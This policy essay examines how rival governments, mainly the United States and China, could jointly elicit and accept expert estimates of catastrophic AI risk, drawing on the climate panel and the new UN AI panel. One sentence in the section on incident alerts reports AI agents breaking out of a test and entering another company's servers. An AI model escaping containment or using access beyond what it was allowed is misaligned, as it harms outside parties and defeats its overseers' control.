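The panel does use probabilities, but more loosely than an elicitation does. Its authors write "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%. They choose the term by discussion, so readers can't see what each author would have said alone or how accurate that author has been. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees.

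The line-by-line approval can let a government determined enough to hold up the meeting keep the material it finds most awkward out of the summary. In 2014 delegates removed charts that grouped countries by income from the summary on reducing emissions, because some governments feared that such groupings would be used against them in climate negotiations. The charts' data remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

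The panel's first report, in 1990, helped lead to the UN climate convention of 1992, but approval doesn't oblige a government to act on the findings, or even to praise them. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate conference in Poland "welcome" the report.

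## What would make an AI elicitation acceptable to rival governments

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a smaller counterpart to the climate panel. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must write one report a year summarizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) exclude military AI from the panel's work and bar it from prescribing policy. Because the panel's mandate covers existing research, someone else would probably have to run a new elicitation. But the arguments over the panel's membership are good evidence of what governments will object to.

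### The UN panel and its critics

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members, according to the panel's *FAQ*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly. He had to consider expertise, geography and gender, give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and choose no more than two people of any one nationality or affiliation. Governments seem to have bargained over these terms. Government nominations and the nationality limit were in the United Nations' June 2025 draft, missing from the July draft, and back in the final text.

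On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list of 40 experts for the AI panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states cast no vote. The American delegate, Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that she also complained that the selection wasn't transparent, and said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies open to authoritarian influence. The United States objected even though two of the 40 experts are American, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

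Supporters had doubts too. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. The British representative urged the panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a "core issue".

Governments have a different role in the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI that the British government commissioned after its 2023 AI summit. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also co-chairs the UN panel. For the first full edition, published in January 2025, 30 governments, including those of the United States and China, nominated people to an advisory panel. The UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also nominated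 people. The nominees commented on drafts, but the independent writers had the final say. *Time* reported that the United States withheld its support from the second edition, published in February 2026.

### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) calls the discussion "candid and constructive". The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for national security.

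President Trump and President Xi agreed in September 2026 on a new dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling it the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, but researchers use the term for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. An organiser who copied each government's term into its panel's questionnaire would be asking the two panels about different things.

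The September text promises only an exchange of views on risks and benefits. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel or what happens after an alert.

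Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

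Each side has reasons to distrust an estimate that the other helped produce. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the Beijing trade professor Cui Fan argues that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. Someone who believes this could see a high estimate of the risk from American experts as an excuse to hold China back.

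American officials worry about Chinese AI tools being used in cyberattacks and about international rules that would slow American companies. On the day of the Shenzhen talks, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's and Xi's opposing positions. Trump said the next day that "Whoever wins SI wins". A president who thinks this has little reason to welcome a risk estimate that other countries could use to argue for slower AI development.

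There is also some demand for cooperation. AI Safety in China, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, reports that the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. A commentary from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, criticises Beijing for not setting out a clear public agenda for the dialogue and for letting the United States shape much of it. Similarly, if one side drafted the questions for an elicitation, the other would have a reason to reject the answers.

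### Credible, relevant and fair

David Cash, William Clark and colleagues (2003) found in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* that scientific advice has to be credible, salient and legitimate to influence decisions. Credible advice rests on scientifically sound evidence and arguments, salient advice is relevant to the decision, and legitimate advice comes from people who were unbiased and treated opposing values and interests fairly. Cash and colleagues warned that efforts to improve one of these qualities often damage another.

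Most of the American objections to the UN panel concern legitimacy. Lovelace criticised how the UN chose the members and who might influence them, and the panel had published no scientific work for her to criticise. Ukraine's complaint about the Russian banker also concerns legitimacy, since a conflict of interest is a reason to doubt someone's fairness even if he knows the subject well. China's request for more attention to capacity-building is about relevance.

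An assessment can also remain legitimate to one government after losing credibility with another. New data ruined the credibility of the 1958 report on detecting nuclear tests in Washington, but Moscow still considered the report legitimate. A government's approval of an elicitation procedure means most if it comes before the result, because afterwards the government may approve only because it likes the number.

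### Who chooses the experts

Governments are most likely to accept a panel if they nominate its members, but this lets a ministry pick people who agree with it. The organisers can weaken this control by asking for more names than there are places and choosing among them by lot. Suppose a government has 10 loyal experts who will say whatever it wants. If it fills a panel of 10 itself, all 10 will be loyal. If it has to name 30 and the organisers draw 10, about three will be. This works only if the government has fewer than 30 loyal experts, and a large country may have more.

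Scientific academies could nominate the experts instead, and they have worked together on sensitive subjects before. The US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese scientists published a joint glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms in 2008, and an AI elicitation in two languages would need similar preparation. But the American academy is private and the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution, so nomination by academies would still give Beijing more control than Washington. Academies also tend to honour senior professors and might overlook the engineers who know the newest models.

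Experts could instead nominate one another, with each side able to veto the other's candidates. This keeps out anyone a government finds intolerable. But many AI researchers have stated their views on catastrophe in public, so a government could also use its vetoes to shift the result. Suppose the ten American candidates would put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Vetoing the three with the highest estimates would lower the group's median from 2.5% to 1%.

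| Candidates that the other side strikes | Mean of those who remain | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 2.5% |
| The one at 40% | 4.7% | 2% |
| The three at 10%, 20% and 40% | 1.7% | 1% |

Three vetoes cut the mean by almost four-fifths, although none of the remaining experts has changed her mind. Requiring a written reason for each veto, and accepting only conflicts of interest, would limit this effect. That rule would allow Ukraine's objection to the Russian nominee but not an objection to someone's opinions.

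The best arrangement would probably let governments, academies and professional bodies propose experts, have an independent committee choose among them, and allow each government to reject one or two people if it published its reasons. The UN's procedure is similar, except that governments could only approve or reject the whole list. The committee would also have to publish how it chose, because one of Washington's complaints was that the UN's selection was secretive.

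### How large each panel should be

Rival governments usually want equal numbers of experts on each side. But expertise isn't evenly spread, so a country with many leading laboratories may have to leave out people who know more than some of the other side's members. An organiser can instead let the panels differ in size and give each country half the total weight, so that sending more people gives a government no extra influence.

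If the two panels are weighted equally, unequal panel sizes reduce precision only a little. Suppose there are 100 experts and their log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, as before. With 50 on each panel, the standard error of the equally weighted log-odds pool is ½ × √(4/50 + 4/50), or 0.20. With 80 on one panel and 20 on the other, it is ½ × √(4/80 + 4/20), or 0.25. However, the smaller panel would be outnumbered four to one in any mixed discussion, so the organisers should include equal numbers from each panel in those discussions, even if the panels differ in size.

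The UN's limit of two people per nationality prevents any country from dominating a panel of 40, but it leaves too few experts for useful national comparisons. With two experts from each country, the odds that typical Chinese and American experts give would have to differ about fiftyfold to be distinguishable from chance.

An exercise between only two countries has a legitimacy problem, because the countries it leaves out would also suffer in a catastrophe. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, told the Assembly that it wants a fair part in shaping AI governance. But including more countries would make it harder to agree on the weights. A reasonable compromise is to begin with two panels, let other countries observe the procedure, and publish the questionnaire so that anyone can put it to their own experts.

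### Fixing the rules first

Both governments should agree on the questions, seed questions, weights and pooling formula before anyone answers, because the choice of formula alone can decide whether a project passes a risk limit. The seed questions have to stay secret until then, but the organisers can publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed file, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file.

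A government can still guess what the experts will say and bargain accordingly. The log-odds pool gives a lower figure than the linear pool whenever experts disagree about a small risk, so a government that wants its projects to go ahead will prefer it. Testing the formulas on invented answers wouldn't remove this preference, but the governments could negotiate the formula and the limit together. In the earlier example, with a 2% limit, the log-odds pool gave 1.6% and the linear pool 2.75%, so a government that accepts the log-odds pool could ask for a 1.2% limit in return. The project would then stop under either formula.

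Another objection is that AI changes too fast for fixed questions. LEAP's programming forecast for 2030 came true soon after the survey closed. Organisers could allow changes to the questions between rounds if both sides consent, and set a date for repeating the exercise. Without that date, a government that likes the first figure can treat it as permanent, as the Soviet Union did with the 1958 estimates.

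The British request to the UN panel came after the Assembly had appointed the members, so they have to write rules for settling disagreements when they may already know who disagrees with whom. Scientists summarising research can probably manage this, but panels from rival states, whose governments have a stake in the number, probably need the rules before their members are appointed.

### Secret answers and public reasons

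Experts speak more freely if nobody may reveal who said what. *International AI Safety Dialogues*, from the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends this rule for meetings between American and Chinese experts. It also considers keeping the participant list secret, but warns that this could make the meeting less credible. One solution it offers is to name only some participants. It also suggests publishing a summary afterwards, which could show that experts in both countries are worried about the same risks.

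An elicitation needs to protect experts more than a meeting does, because a ministry can ask its experts what they answered. A secret ballot protects voters partly because they can't prove how they voted, so nobody can reliably buy or punish a vote. Experts should likewise get no receipt for their answers. But without a receipt, an expert can't prove that the organisers recorded her answer wrongly. To catch such errors, the organisers could have one clerk from each country and one from the host check the entries with her, then destroy the link between her name and her answers after the last round.

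Written reasons can also reveal who wrote them. If only one member of the Chinese panel has worked on a particular safety test, she identifies herself by mentioning it. The host can paraphrase the reasons and let each expert approve the new wording. If an expert's reason is a secret test result, she can't publish it at all. She could state that her estimate relies on evidence she can't share, and the organisers could report how many estimates do. If half of one panel's answers rest on secret evidence, the other government will trust them less, perhaps with good reason.

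### Results by panel, with dissents

Reporting each panel's results separately shows whether the panels agree. Dissenting statements explain views that a median hides, such as why two experts think the danger is ten times larger than their colleagues do.

The objection to publishing each country's results separately is that it increases the pressure on experts. When the organisers publish only a pooled figure, no government can see that its own panel contradicted it. If the organisers publish a Chinese median of 15% while Beijing insists that its AI is safe, the officials who chose the panel may have to explain the result. They will know this beforehand and may try to influence the answers.

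Publishing every answer, even anonymously, can reveal who gave which one. If nine members of a ten-person panel tell their ministry what they answered, the ministry can cross those answers off the published list and identify the tenth member's. Publishing only the median and the range of the middle half of answers makes this much harder, and larger panels make it harder still. Organisers can still publish dissenting arguments, as long as they don't reveal when only one person made an argument.

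### A host neither side controls

The UN panel has strong formal protections from its host. The UN staff who support it don't direct its scientific work, and the UN doesn't review or approve its findings. The US government objected anyway, partly because it doubts that the UN should assess AI at all. Formal independence therefore isn't enough, because the governments involved also have to accept the host.

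A third country could host the elicitation, much as Sweden proposed the group of seismologists. Singapore and Switzerland are plausible candidates, though both depend on trade with the United States and China, so either government could threaten them. The threat matters less if the host has few decisions to make. It could hold the experts' answers, run the agreed formula, and publish on a date fixed in the contract. If the host could pick the date, the governments would lobby it to publish when it suited them.

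An institution from each country could also host the elicitation jointly. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have long run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, and Brookings (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Unofficial talks can explore a subject before governments have settled their positions. Governments can easily ignore the results, which is part of why they allow such talks. The unofficial 2009 study of Iran's missiles still reached senior officials in both capitals.

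### What the figure will be used for

A government that doesn't know how others will use an estimate may fear that a figure meant for discussion will later appear in a proposal to shut its laboratories. Agreeing on the use in advance reduces this fear. It also makes the estimate more relevant, in Cash and colleagues' sense, because the organisers can ask the questions that matter for the decision.

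The more a risk estimate affects policy, the more a government gains by distorting it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes keeping technical exchange on risk assessment separate from negotiation, so that neither side has to give something up in return for taking part. Limits on releasing models might follow once the two sides have built some trust. Busy ministers and the best experts may give little attention to an exercise with no consequences. It would still produce a record of how experts answered when little was at stake, which could be compared with answers from a later exercise.

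Between these extremes, the governments could use the elicitation to decide which incidents warrant an alert through the incident channel. They have not said publicly which ones do. Each panel could consider about ten kinds of incident, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test and entering another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. For each kind, the experts would estimate the chance that it would cause at least 1,000 deaths within a month if the other government got no warning. The governments could agree to send an alert for every kind where either panel's median estimate was above one in a thousand.

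An unnecessary alert does little harm, so neither government has much reason to slant its experts' answers, and there is no need to pool them. The organisers would also learn whether the procedure works before anyone uses it to stop a project. However, governments may not want to report incidents that embarrass them, a problem that no estimate can fix.

### Acceptance against accuracy

Letting governments nominate the experts makes a panel's results harder for them to disown, but it also makes the panel less independent. Suppose both countries' experts believe the risk is 10%, but one government's nominees all say 5%. Averaging the answers, with each country given equal weight, yields 7.5%, a quarter below what the experts believe. Governments might accept this distortion to get a joint estimate, but readers need some way to detect it. If the organisers publish the questionnaire, a university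 or nonprofit can put the same questions to independent experts from that country, including some who live abroad. A large gap between the two groups' answers would justify asking why, though it wouldn't prove that the nominees had lied, since emigrants may hold different views from experts who stayed.

Performance weighting may improve accuracy, but it can leave a whole country with almost no weight. Acceptance should take priority here, because keeping both governments involved matters far more than the small improvement in best guesses that performance weights have brought on other subjects. Both sides could still agree beforehand to publish the performance-weighted result across panels as a check.

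That check might show that one panel did much worse, which its government would dislike. But if governments refuse even to publish the scores, readers have to take both panels' competence on trust.

### How to judge a proposed exercise

A reader can ask these questions about any proposal:

1. Who could keep an expert off a panel, and did they have to publish a reason?
2. Would a country gain influence by sending more people or inviting its allies?
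3. Did both governments publicly accept the questions, weights and pooling formula before anyone answered?
4. Did people from both countries test the questions in both languages?
5. Can a government find out what one of its own experts answered?
6. Does the report show each panel's spread of answers, the reasons and the dissents?
7. Can either government delay publication or cut off the money on its own?
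8. What have the governments agreed to do if the figure is high, and what if it is low?
9. When will the panels answer again?
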